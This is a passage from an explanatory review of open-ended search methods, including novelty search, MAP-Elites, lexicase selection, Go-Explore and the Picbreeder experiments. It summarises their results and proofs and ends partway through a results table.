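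Removing the outer walls nearly eliminated novelty search's advantage. A robot outside the maze can reach a new place just by driving at a slightly different angle, so it no longer has to learn how to avoid walls. The objective-driven version did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search works best when the task limits what candidates can do. Where it doesn't, a designer can impose limits, for example by requiring candidates to meet a minimum standard.

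### A good descriptor requires knowledge of the task

Novelty search needs no measure of progress, but its designer still has to decide which differences count as novel. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much this choice matters. Their candidates were lists of four points on a 100 × 100 grid, all starting in one corner, and the goal was to move the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points had no effect on success.

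With only the first point in the descriptor, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When the descriptor also included two of the irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs did not succeed within two million evaluations. With all three, 29 runs failed. The search was using evaluations on new arrangements of the irrelevant points.

Merging behaviours can help the search or do it great harm, depending on which ones the designer merges. This grid is symmetrical, so a point at (20, 70) has the same prospects as one at (70, 20). Treating such pairs as identical cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Kistemaker and Whiteson then folded the grid along its other diagonal. This gave the same number of distinct behaviours but made the starting corner and the goal look the same, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

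Kistemaker and Whiteson explain these results through a candidate's prospects, meaning the probability that its descendants will reach each level of fitness after a given number of mutations. A good descriptor merges candidates with similar prospects and separates those with different ones. Like clade metaproductivity, a candidate's prospects depend on descendants that don't yet exist. Calculating them would require knowing the fitness of every candidate, which is impossible on a realistic problem and would make the search unnecessary. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may in general be as difficult as solving the problem.

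Lehman and Stanley had credited the success with 400-number descriptors to NEAT, which tries simple networks first and so avoids getting lost among complicated behaviours. Kistemaker and Whiteson's maze results suggest a less impressive explanation. On the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions were closely correlated with its final one, so a long descriptor added little information to a short one. On the medium maze, the correlation was weaker, and recording eight positions instead of one slowed the search.

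Results from a third maze, shaped like a star, contradict the simple rule. The star maze's correlation was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, yet the search did much better in the star maze with eight positions than with one. Many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors after taking different routes, and Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the route a robot took affected what its descendants could do. It is therefore hard to tell in advance which descriptor will work, even for a robot in a maze.

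### Sampling behaviours evenly

Stephane Doncieux, Alban Laflaquière and Alexandre Coninx propose a model in *Novelty search* (2019) in which the search acts, in the long run, like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. An engineer can only generate networks, and random networks may nearly all do the same few things. A search that spreads its candidates evenly over the places a robot can stop has overcome that problem.

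The model may also explain why large behaviour spaces cause trouble. If the goal takes up a thousandth of the space, uniform sampling finds it after about 1,000 evaluations on average. If the space becomes 100 times larger and the goal stays the same size, the average rises to 100,000. Without outer walls, the space has no fixed size, and the goal's share of it shrinks as the robots spread out.

However, uniform sampling only describes where the search ends up, not how long it takes to get there. On the 100 × 100 grid, uniform sampling would put the first point in the right corner once in 10,000 evaluations, whether or not the descriptor included irrelevant points. The actual search took over six times as long with the best plain descriptor, and with four points it often had not succeeded after two million evaluations. It had to spread from one corner in steps of at most three squares, and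 each irrelevant point gave it more directions to spread in.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, object that a search with an archive should do better than uniform sampling, because it can avoid places it has already visited. The gain is limited, though. If the space were divided into 1,000 equal cells, a search that never entered one twice would still need about 500 visits on average to find the goal, compared with about 1,000 for random sampling. Bowman and Grindrod also found that archives built by random mutation fill high-dimensional spaces poorly. In six dimensions, non-overlapping balls around the stored points filled about 0.5% of the volume, whereas the best arrangement fills 37%.

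Novelty search may keep making its candidates more evolvable even after it has filled the space. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) measures a candidate's evolvability by how much of the reachable behaviour space its mutated offspring cover, and how evenly. In its experiments, novelty search kept producing evolvable candidates long after it had reached the boundaries of the space. One plausible reason is that the thinly populated areas keep moving, and a parent with widely scattered offspring is more likely to have one in such an area. This measure differs from what the Huxley machine estimates because it is based on how varied the offspring are, not how good they are.

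### What the archive does

Lehman and Stanley included an archive to keep the search from returning to places it had already explored. Without this record, a population could move back and forth between areas, and each would count as new every time.

Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that this explanation is at best incomplete, because a large archive can make a search go back, which can be useful. In their experiment, the reachable behaviours formed a spiral, with neighbouring turns close together in a straight line but far apart along the spiral. Measuring novelty by straight-line distance therefore gave the crowded centre low scores. Mutations also moved candidates further on the outer turns. Without an archive, the population stayed near the outer edge.

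With an unlimited archive, the outer turns gradually filled with stored points and lost their novelty. The population then moved back towards the centre, later outwards again, and eventually covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50 to 200 entries were too small to cause a full return, and the search succeeded reliably only with more than 1,000. This suggests that the archive corrects a bias in where the search goes. But a spiral has only one path between any two points, which makes going back unusually important.

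*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) reported a different result from tests of archives in six mazes, with 180 runs for each setting. An archive of randomly chosen candidates led to more solved runs and more even exploration than one that stored the most novel candidates. Yet a search with no archive that compared each robot with its five nearest neighbours (k = 5) was not significantly less successful than the best search with either kind of archive. Leaving out the archive was clearly harmful when the search compared each robot with the whole population instead.

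A maze robot can often do without an archive, but more complicated behaviour may require one. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, warn that finding the nearest neighbours takes longer as the archive grows, while limiting its size can let the search return to behaviours it has already explored. Distances also become less informative when a descriptor contains many numbers, because the nearest and furthest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. Their alternative trains one network to match the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. Its error is small for behaviours it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the measure of novelty, without an archive or neighbours.

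### Whether novelty is itself an objective

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as having no objective except to keep finding new behaviours. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that it has a clear objective if one looks at the archive instead of single candidates. A good archive contains a behaviour close to every possible one, without storing near-duplicates.

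Suppose, to simplify the entry rule, that k = 1 and the archive accepts a candidate only if it is more than ε from every stored one. Any two stored candidates are then more than ε apart. When the archive can accept nothing further, every point in the space must lie within ε of a stored candidate. Mathematicians call such a set an ε-net. Bowman and Grindrod similarly describe the "meta-objectives" of reaching far and leaving no large holes, and they note that these conflict.

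Wiegand also questions the common description of novelty search as divergent, meaning that it keeps spreading outwards. In experiments where candidates were lists of five unbounded numbers, the archive stopped extending its coverage within 500 generations and mostly filled gaps in the region it already occupied. This shows that a novelty search can stall even with unlimited room, though these searches were much simpler than Lehman and Stanley's. They had at most 16 parents and measured distance between the candidates' own numbers rather than between their behaviours.

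Wiegand is right that novelty search maximises something. It uses novelty as its fitness, and an evenly filled archive is a fixed standard for judging a run. But that standard doesn't refer to the maze's exit, so the search can't get stuck in a dead end just because the dead end is close to the exit. The designer's goal affects the search through the choice of descriptor. Describing each robot by where it stops works well for a maze because the goal is a place to stop. If Lehman and Stanley had described each robot by its average speed, the search would have rewarded new speeds and might never have found the exit.

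### Where novelty search has an advantage

No search method can be the best in general. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all searches that never test a candidate twice do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, which allows eight sets of scores. If A scores 1, four sets remain possible, and B and C each score 1 in two of them, so A's score gives no reason to try B before C. Behaviour descriptors don't help, because when every set of scores is equally likely, behaviour has no connection with the score. If novelty search beats objective-driven search on deceptive mazes, it must lose on other problems. But real problems are not drawn at random from all possible ones, so the theorem doesn't settle which method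 is better on the problems people want to solve.

The founding result on deceptive mazes has held up well. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the experiment in 2009 without NEAT and that rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest. When Salehi and colleagues reran a deceptive maze, objective-driven search got trapped in dead ends and novelty search reached the goal. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) tested both methods on four mazes designed by hand and 60 generated by a program, and found that novelty search reached solutions significantly faster than objective-driven search.

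A related method, surprise search, did slightly better still. It uses at least two earlier generations to predict where the population is heading, and rewards candidates that end up somewhere else. If the typical stopping place has moved from 2 to 4 metres along a corridor, the search predicts 6 metres next. A robot that goes back to 2 metres then gets a higher reward than one that reaches 6, even though robots have stopped at 2 metres before. Gravina and colleagues found that surprise search solved the generated mazes more often than novelty search and was faster on average. This supports the argument that going back can be useful.

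Two of the original explanations have less support. Gomes and colleagues found that a simple evolutionary algorithm with fixed wiring and well-chosen settings did about as well as NEAT, so novelty search doesn't depend on networks that grow from simple to complex. Ignoring the objective completely wasn't the best policy either. Across the six mazes, the two most successful methods rewarded both novelty and fitness, and they succeeded in significantly more runs than novelty alone. In their review of earlier work, they add that novelty search can struggle in vast behaviour spaces because it explores regions irrelevant to the task.

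Nearly all these comparisons use mazes, where a two-number descriptor happens to suit the goal. More recent work mostly uses novelty search for a different purpose, to collect varied results when there is no single goal to reach:

- *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses novelty as the only reward to find out what a group of simple robots can do. A trained network produces the descriptors, and the system sorts the results into clusters and gives the user a typical behaviour from each.
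- *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) evolves fitness landscapes themselves, to obtain test problems whose local peaks connect in different ways. It uses the same average distance and archive threshold as the original method.
- *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) searches for novelty in several tasks at once and finds more novel solutions than separate searches do.

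Researchers have also tried to make novelty search more efficient or to replace it. *BEACON* (2024) adapts Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose what to test next, so that novelty search needs fewer evaluations. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) rewards robots for correctly predicting their own sensor readings, which is almost the opposite of surprise search. Separate runs settle on different behaviours, and their variety is competitive with that of novelty search. These studies treat novelty search as an established way to produce variety. They measure that variety but do not test whether novelty search reaches a stated goal sooner than pursuing the goal directly.

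## Keeping many different solutions while still rewarding quality

Novelty search protects stepping stones by ignoring the objective. A search can protect them and still reward quality if each candidate can replace only lower-scoring candidates of its own kind. Quality diversity methods work this way, looking for the best candidate of each of many kinds.

Lehman and Stanley proposed an early method of this kind in 2011. According to Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), Lehman and Stanley argued that a contest for speed among bacteria, butterflies and badgers does nothing to produce the fastest bacterium. They therefore judged each candidate by its novelty and by its performance compared with the 15 candidates closest to it in behaviour. Mouret and Clune's method, MAP-Elites, is simpler and has become the most popular of these methods.

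### One winner per cell

The designer of a MAP-Elites search chooses a behaviour descriptor and divides its possible values into cells, such as ranges of height and weight for a robot. The archive holds at most one candidate per cell. The search then runs as follows:

1. Create some random candidates, and store the highest-scoring one in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its candidate.
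3. Work out the copy's score and cell.
4. If that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score only determines which candidate each cell keeps. It doesn't affect which of these candidates become parents, because every filled cell is equally likely to be picked.

Suppose an engineer wants a fast walking robot and uses six cells, one for each combination of weight (light, medium or heavy) and number of legs (two or four). The archive starts with two four-legged robots, a light one with a speed of 5 and a medium one with a speed of 6. The search then makes four children.

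| Parent | Child | Child's speed | Child's cell beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, medium (6) | Two legs, medium | 1 | Empty | Stored |
| Four legs, medium (6) | Four legs, light | 4 | Speed 5 | Discarded |
| Two legs, medium (1) | Two legs, light | 3 | Empty | Stored |
| Two legs, light (3) | Two legs, light | 8 | Speed 3 | Replaces the old robot |

A search that kept the two fastest robots would have dropped the one with a speed of 1. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other robot is in its cell, and two generations later one of its descendants is the fastest robot of all. MAP-Elites still eliminates candidates by score, including a robot with a speed of 4. Fitness sharing and islands also restrict competition, but they don't reserve a place for a kind of candidate that scores badly.

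Mouret and Clune tested the method on neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. They sorted the networks into cells by how much wiring each used and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs with equal numbers of evaluations, the best network from MAP-Elites was significantly better than the best from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, from Lehman and Stanley's 2011 method or from random sampling. Most stored networks had parents in nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen networks passed through many parts of the grid. That fits the idea of stepping stones, although it doesn't prove that the indirect routes were necessary. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment.

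### Returning before exploring

The most famous result from this kind of archive concerns Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. At the time, the usual approach was to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued that this approach has two faults. The agent uses up the bonuses on the way to a promising place, so if it wanders off, it gets no bonus for returning. And when it tries to return, it keeps taking random exploratory actions. If 5% of its actions are random and any random action ruins the route, it will complete a 100-step route only 0.6% of the time.

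Go-Explore stores game situations in cells, together with the actions that led to them. It picks a stored situation, returns to it without exploring, and only then takes random actions. It stores any situation that falls in a new cell, and replaces the one already in a cell if the new route scored higher or was shorter. The simplest version assigns situations to cells by shrinking the screen image to a coarse grey picture, so similar screens share a cell.

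In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported an average score of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm. A better descriptor, in which the cells instead recorded the character's position, room, level and keys, raised the average about 40-fold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

These scores relied on a simulator that can save and restore its state, which let the algorithm return to earlier situations exactly and with almost no computation. A physical robot cannot do this. Exploration also produced only fixed lists of actions, which fail as soon as the game varies, so the researchers then trained a network to imitate the best routes under random disturbances. They acknowledged a debate over whether restoring states is fair, and the comparison with algorithms that had to play every game from the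 start is uneven. Access to the simulator alone was not enough, though, since a standard planning algorithm that also had it scored zero on this game. A later version of Go-Explore used a trained policy to return to stored situations instead of restoring them.

### Proofs about MAP-Elites

Mathematical analysis can separate the effect of the archive from such advantages. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, with one cell for each possible number of ones. They proved that if each bit flips with probability c/n, for any constant c, the search fills all n + 1 cells in an expected time of at most order n² log n, for any fitness function.

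The argument is short. Take c = 1, and suppose the stored string with the most ones has i of them. The search picks that string with probability at least 1/(n + 1), and flips exactly one of its n − i zeros with probability at least (n − i)/(en). The child enters an empty cell, so its score doesn't matter. Adding up the waiting times shows that the expected time to reach the string of all ones is at most

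e · n(n + 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

For n = 20 this is about 4,100 trials. The bound also holds on the 20-bit jump function, for any valley width. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs about 19,000 trials on that function when the valley has width 3, but only about 1,000 when it has width 2, so it may well be faster at that width.

The guarantee covers any function that depends only on the number of ones, because all the strings in a cell then have the same score. It no longer holds if strings in the same cell have different scores. For example, if zero and one swap meanings at ten of the 20 positions, the search still fills its cells quickly, but the best string now has ten ones and shares a cell with 184,755 others.

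Wide cells can also make the grid slow to fill. Suppose strings of 19 bits are grouped into cells by their number of ones, which is also their fitness. With 20 cells, one for each count, filling the last cell, which holds only the string of zeros, takes about 900 trials once the others are full. With four cells that each cover five counts, filling the last one takes about 119,000 trials, because the neighbouring cell keeps only its fittest string, which has nine ones, and the search must remove at least five of them at once. Bossek and Sudholt proved that on this function the time to fill the grid grows exponentially with the width of the cells.

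### A comparison with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that has the same mutation operator, the same number of random starting candidates and a population as large as the archive. The only difference is that a child competes to replace the occupant of its cell in MAP-Elites and the worst member of the whole population in the other algorithm.

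One of their problems is to choose at most k of n items to maximise a score with diminishing returns. Adding an item never lowers the score, but it adds less to a larger selection. The other problem, set cover, is to choose sets of the least total weight that together contain all m elements.

| | Choosing at most k items | Set cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Number of items chosen | Number of elements covered |
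| What MAP-Elites guarantees | At least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best score | At most ln m + 1 times the least weight |
| Order of its expected time, at most | n²(log n + k) | mn(m + log n + log(w_max/w_min)) |
| What takes the other algorithm exponential expected time on some instance | Doing better than about half the best score | Getting below 2^(m+1)/m times the least weight |

Here w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights of a single set. If the score only roughly follows diminishing returns, the first guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), where γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the score follows them.

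A set cover problem with 20 sets shows how the archive helps. One big set covers all 19 elements and weighs 2²⁰, while each of 19 small sets covers one element and weighs 1. The fitness function penalises missing elements heavily, so any selection with the big set beats any incomplete one. The ordinary algorithm then drops small sets to reduce the weight and ends up with the big set alone. It can improve on that only by flipping all 20 bits at once, which happens about once in 10²⁶ trials. MAP-Elites keeps the lightest selection for each number of covered elements, so it can start from no sets and add small ones until it has all 19, which replace the big set because they weigh only 19 in total.

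The coverage example, which involves choosing at most k items, is less convincing. The limit is about a third of the items, but a random selection contains about half, and every selection over the limit scores −1. The ordinary algorithm therefore gets no guidance towards a permitted selection, while MAP-Elites fills the cells for smaller selections regardless of their score. A penalty that grew with the excess would remove this handicap. The exponential average time in the proof also comes from an extremely unlikely sequence of events followed by an enormous wait, so the proof doesn't show how a typical run would do with a better penalty.

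Both of MAP-Elites' guarantees come from imitating a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the most valuable item in the first problem, or the set with the lowest weight per newly covered element in the second. For the first problem, greedy selection needs at most about nk evaluations, far fewer than the bound for MAP-Elites. So the theorems show an advantage over one evolutionary algorithm, but not over the best method for the task. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, a problem that by definition requires many solutions.

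### Learning the descriptor

The proofs assume that someone has already chosen a suitable descriptor. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) measured how much that choice matters in a deceptive robot maze. MAP-Elites solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations when the descriptor was the robot's final position, but needed about 900,000 when it was the average readings from the robot's laser rangefinders. When the descriptor was the share of time the robot's bumpers touched a wall, MAP-Elites still hadn't solved the maze after a million evaluations.

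Alternatively, a neural network can find the descriptor. In AURORA, the network compresses a record of each robot's states over time into a few numbers, and the search compares robots by those numbers. AURORA retrains the network periodically as new behaviour appears. Coiffard and colleagues' version, AURORA-XCon, also trains the network to place robots with similar scores close together, and at regular intervals it deletes all but the best robot and a random 5% of the rest.

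The table gives the median best score over 20 runs of a million evaluations. Higher is better, and 0 means the robot reached the goal. TD3 is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant maze | Wheeled-robot maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolutionary algorithm | 1,345 | 4,722 | −15.8 | −12.1 |
| TD3 | 3,275 | 5,037 | −15.9 | – |
| MAP-Elites, descriptor chosen by hand | 3,809 | 6,713 | −3.8 | 0 |
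| AURORA | 2,532 | 6,531 | −4.5 | 0 |
| AURORA-XCon | 5,115 | 6,951 | −3.2 | 0 |

The wheeled-robot maze is the cleanest test of whether variety helps. The ordinary algorithm there used a variation operator developed for MAP-Elites and also picked its parents at random, but it kept only the highest scorers and never got out of the dead ends. On the other three tasks, the last three methods also improved their candidates with gradients like TD3's, an advantage the ordinary algorithm lacked, so TD3 is the fairer comparison there. It came close on Walker but fell well short on the ant maze, even though it trained its reward-predicting networks about 170 times as much.

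AURORA-XCon significantly beat the hand-chosen descriptor on both running tasks, although its Walker scores varied widely between runs. In the wheeled-robot maze, where the robot's stopping place is an obvious descriptor, AURORA took 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites, and AURORA-XCon took three times as many. With XCon, scores on the objective also affect which robots count as different.

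MAP-Elites did much worse in similar mazes in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), where it found a path in 7 of 60 runs, ten on each of six tasks. Ordinary novelty search succeeded in 30 runs, and the paper's own method in 59. That method searches two related mazes at once, pushes new candidates away from networks that either search has tried recently, and sometimes tests a candidate from one maze in the other. A version that shared candidates between mazes without pushing them away from recent networks succeeded in 44 runs, so sharing and pushing both seem to help.

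The low figure for MAP-Elites is probably due to a small budget. Each run had about 80,000 evaluations per task for a grid of 10,000 cells, or eight per cell, while MAP-Elites took up to 200,000 evaluations in Coiffard and colleagues' maze. The objective also has little effect in such a grid when the task is a maze, because robots that stop in the same small cell are almost equally far from the goal and so differ little in quality.

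### Splitting the objective instead

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, solved deceptive problems without a grid or a measure of novelty. One of their tasks was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A tour's score is the number of squares the knight visits before it breaks a rule. A tour that misses one square has an almost perfect score but may differ greatly from a complete one, so high scores can mislead the search. They divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the visited squares in each, so the counts still add up to the original score.

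They chose parents by lexicase selection, which works like this:

1. Put the parts of the score in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the highest score on the first part.
3. Among those, keep only the highest scorers on the next part, and continue down the list.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If several remain after the last part, pick one at random.

The search draws a new order for every parent. The table shows the chance of selection for five tours on a board divided into quarters of 16 squares.

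| Tour | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 1/2 |
| B | 16 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 28 | 1/6 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 28 | 1/4 |
| D | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 26 | 1/12 |
| E | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 44 | 0 |

Ranking tours by their totals would favour A and E. Lexicase selection never picks E, because A does better in every quarter. Half the time, it picks a tour that covers one quarter completely and does badly elsewhere.

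With 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites, whose cells recorded the knight's last square. In a deceptive robot maze, Boldi and colleagues split the reward for progress towards the goal according to where the robot earned it. Every split version reached the goal sooner than MAP-Elites did, while the version with the undivided score did not reach it. All the methods used the same mutations and the same number of evaluations, and the results are averaged over ten runs.

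This is the strongest evidence against blaming objectives themselves. The split and undivided versions had the same goal and the same total score, so the failure came from ranking every candidate by a single sum. Lehman and Stanley's advice to abandon objectives is too broad, at least for problems like these.

The result doesn't show that variety is unnecessary, because lexicase selection itself preserves specialists. When each part of the score belongs to one region of a maze, it protects robots that do well in different places, much as a grid would. Splitting the score also gives the search information about where the robot earned each reward, which the total leaves out. Splitting the reward by time instead, so that each part covered one stretch of the run, worked about as well in the deceptive maze. The way of splitting mattered more in another version of the task, where the aim was to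 reach as many places as possible with little energy.

Some scores have no useful parts. If a robot earns nothing until it reaches the goal, every early candidate scores zero on every part. Lexicase selection also never chooses a candidate that is worse than another on every part, although MAP-Elites would keep that candidate if its cell were empty.

### The costs of a grid

Someone has to choose the cells. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes this choice as the main challenge of MAP-Elites, especially when there are many features or their values have no clear limits. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Quality-Diversity with Limited Resources* (2024) lists three sources for a descriptor: an expert, a network trained without labels, and human feedback. An expert may not know which differences matter, while a learned descriptor adds training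 time and makes results vary more between runs.

A grid also spreads evaluations thinly. If 10,000 cells are full and only one holds a parent that can lead to the best solution, MAP-Elites picks that parent once in 10,000 trials on average. If the improvement takes 100 attempts from that parent, the search needs a million trials on average. On an easy problem, this only slows the search. When fitness is the number of ones in an n-bit string, a hill climber reaches the best string in time of order n log n, while MAP-Elites with one cell per count takes about n times as long.

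Some methods try to reduce the number of evaluations needed. Go-Explore favours cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) observes that the best candidates of different kinds often have much in common, and uses those similarities to create new candidates with fewer evaluations. Both methods depend on a guess about where improvements will come from, and a wrong guess takes evaluations away from cells where they would have helped more.

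Finally, a grid protects only the differences its descriptor records. In the searches for fast GPU kernels, a new design was often slower at first than the best kernel so far. A grid with a cell for each design would keep that slow first version while the search improved it. A grid sorted by code length would discard it as soon as a faster kernel of similar length appeared, even if the two designs were very different.

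## Whether ambitious results come from aiming at them

MAP-Elites and lexicase selection both keep an objective and change how the search uses it. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, drew a more radical conclusion in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the book argues that setting a clear goal can push truly great discoveries further away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

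1. An ambitious result is many steps away from anything that exists today.
2. Most of those steps do not resemble the result.
3. A search that aims at the result keeps what resembles it and discards the rest.
4. Such a search therefore discards steps it needs, and it fails more often the more ambitious the result is.

The book uses the computer as one example. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio. A patron in 1910 who funded whatever most resembled a computer would have backed mechanical calculators instead of vacuum tubes.

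Suppose a route to the result has 50 steps, and a search that ranks candidates by resemblance to the result keeps each needed step with probability 0.9. The search then has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of completing the route, or about 0.5%, compared with 35% if the route had only ten steps. So even a score that is right nine times out of ten will usually fail on a long route. But if 1,000 independent 50-step routes lead to the result, the chance of completing at least one is over 99%. The argument against searching by resemblance therefore also requires that few routes lead to the result.

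The third premise is also open to question, because people don't have to use a goal to measure how close they are to it. They can work backwards from it, split it into parts, or use it only to recognise success, as novelty search does.

### Breeding pictures

The book's central evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 similar images and, according to Quanta Magazine (2019), typically clicked on whichever was most interesting. The site then showed variations on that choice. Users could publish an image for anyone else to continue from. Stanley started thinking about goals when he was using the site and an alien face unexpectedly turned into a race car.

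Each picture comes from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The program gives the network a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance d from the centre, and the network returns the pixel's brightness. Repeating this for every pixel draws the picture. Each unit applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a pattern built on it is the same on the left and the right. A sine wave repeats, so it produces stripes. A single mutation can change the whole picture in an orderly way. For example, changing sin(10x) to sin(20x) doubles the number of stripes.

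Picbreeder mutated its networks with NEAT, the same method that evolved Lehman and Stanley's maze robots. The first pictures came from networks with one hidden unit and five connections, and later mutations added more units and connections.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced the ancestry of a skull, one of the site's best-known images. It evolved over 74 generations, with contributions from several users. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and nothing about them suggested a skull. Woolley (2012), in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, reports 90 generations for a butterfly and 106 for a car.

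### The same algorithm with a target

Woolley and Stanley then made six such images into targets. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutation code but replaced the user with a score for how closely each picture matched the target. They also gave the search far more resources, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations, so each run could try 4.5 million pictures. They ran the search 20 times for each target.

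The score compares the grey value of every pixel in a 128 × 128 image, and the change in grey between adjacent pixels. If a candidate has the value c where the target has t, the difference counts as

D = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

Fitness is 1 minus the square of the average D, and a run succeeded if its fitness rose above 0.75. The paper equates this threshold with an average error of 5.75%, which is the result if one leaves out the square. But under the published formula, a picture could pass with every value off by almost 14%, so the test may have been more lenient than the paper's figure suggests.

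| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations when matched | Average connections when matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
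| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the targets, since the same algorithm and networks had already produced these images. In the eye's original line of descent, the pictures from the first seven generations or so look nothing like an eye, so a search that selected pictures for their resemblance to it would have rejected them. The one successful run went through pictures that did resemble the eye, and it took about 400 times as many generations as the original.

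### Whether the comparison is fair

The contrast between 74 generations and 30,000 is misleading. Users had to look at only about 1,100 pictures in the skull's own line of descent, but nobody knew beforehand which line would lead to a skull, and the community's search also included every other line. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used records of 9,758 published images and reports that a typical session lasted slightly more than 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, that makes about 2.9 million pictures, not counting sessions that published nothing. The community's search was thus closer in size to one automated run than the generation counts suggest. Still, the 20 runs aimed at the skull tried up to 90 million pictures in total without finding it, while the community found it and thousands of other images.

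A more serious problem is that the skull became a target only after users had found it. Suppose a million different images would strike people as a picture of something, and Picbreeder's users found 10,000 of them. An image named in advance would have had a 1% chance of being among those. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm has shown no tendency to produce the skull again, and they call it virtually impossible for a person to breed it again from scratch. They answer that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting images. That is a fair description of the site, and it is good evidence that a search without a shared target can find many worthwhile things, but not that dropping a particular target is the way to reach it.

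Targets chosen independently of the search would make a better test. Earle and colleagues scored Picbreeder's images by how well they covered 1,824 names of everyday objects from an existing dataset. The human archive scored 0.089, while an archive made by random choices scored 0.080. So people following their interests came closer to such targets than random choices did. But the comparison did not include a search aimed at each object, so we can't tell from it whether aiming helps or hurts.

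### Human taste as a guide

Woolley and Stanley's experiment introduced a target and removed the human judge at the same time. People can see a hint of a face in a few smudges, and they know thousands of objects that a picture might become. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user whose picture of an egg mutates into something like a teapot can start pursuing the teapot. Such a user still rewards resemblance, but to whatever object currently looks promising, so Picbreeder may have had thousands of short-lived goals rather than none.

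Earle and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by rebuilding Picbreeder with AI models in place of people. The agents, mostly running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no target. They chose images, bred them for 20 generations and published the results to a shared archive. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

To measure variety, the researchers placed all the images in a space where similar images are close together and picked 100 widely separated ones. Coverage is the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 together contain every image, so a larger value means a more varied archive. Visual coverage uses the images themselves, while semantic coverage uses one-sentence descriptions of them.

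| Who chose the images | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.681 | 0.730 |
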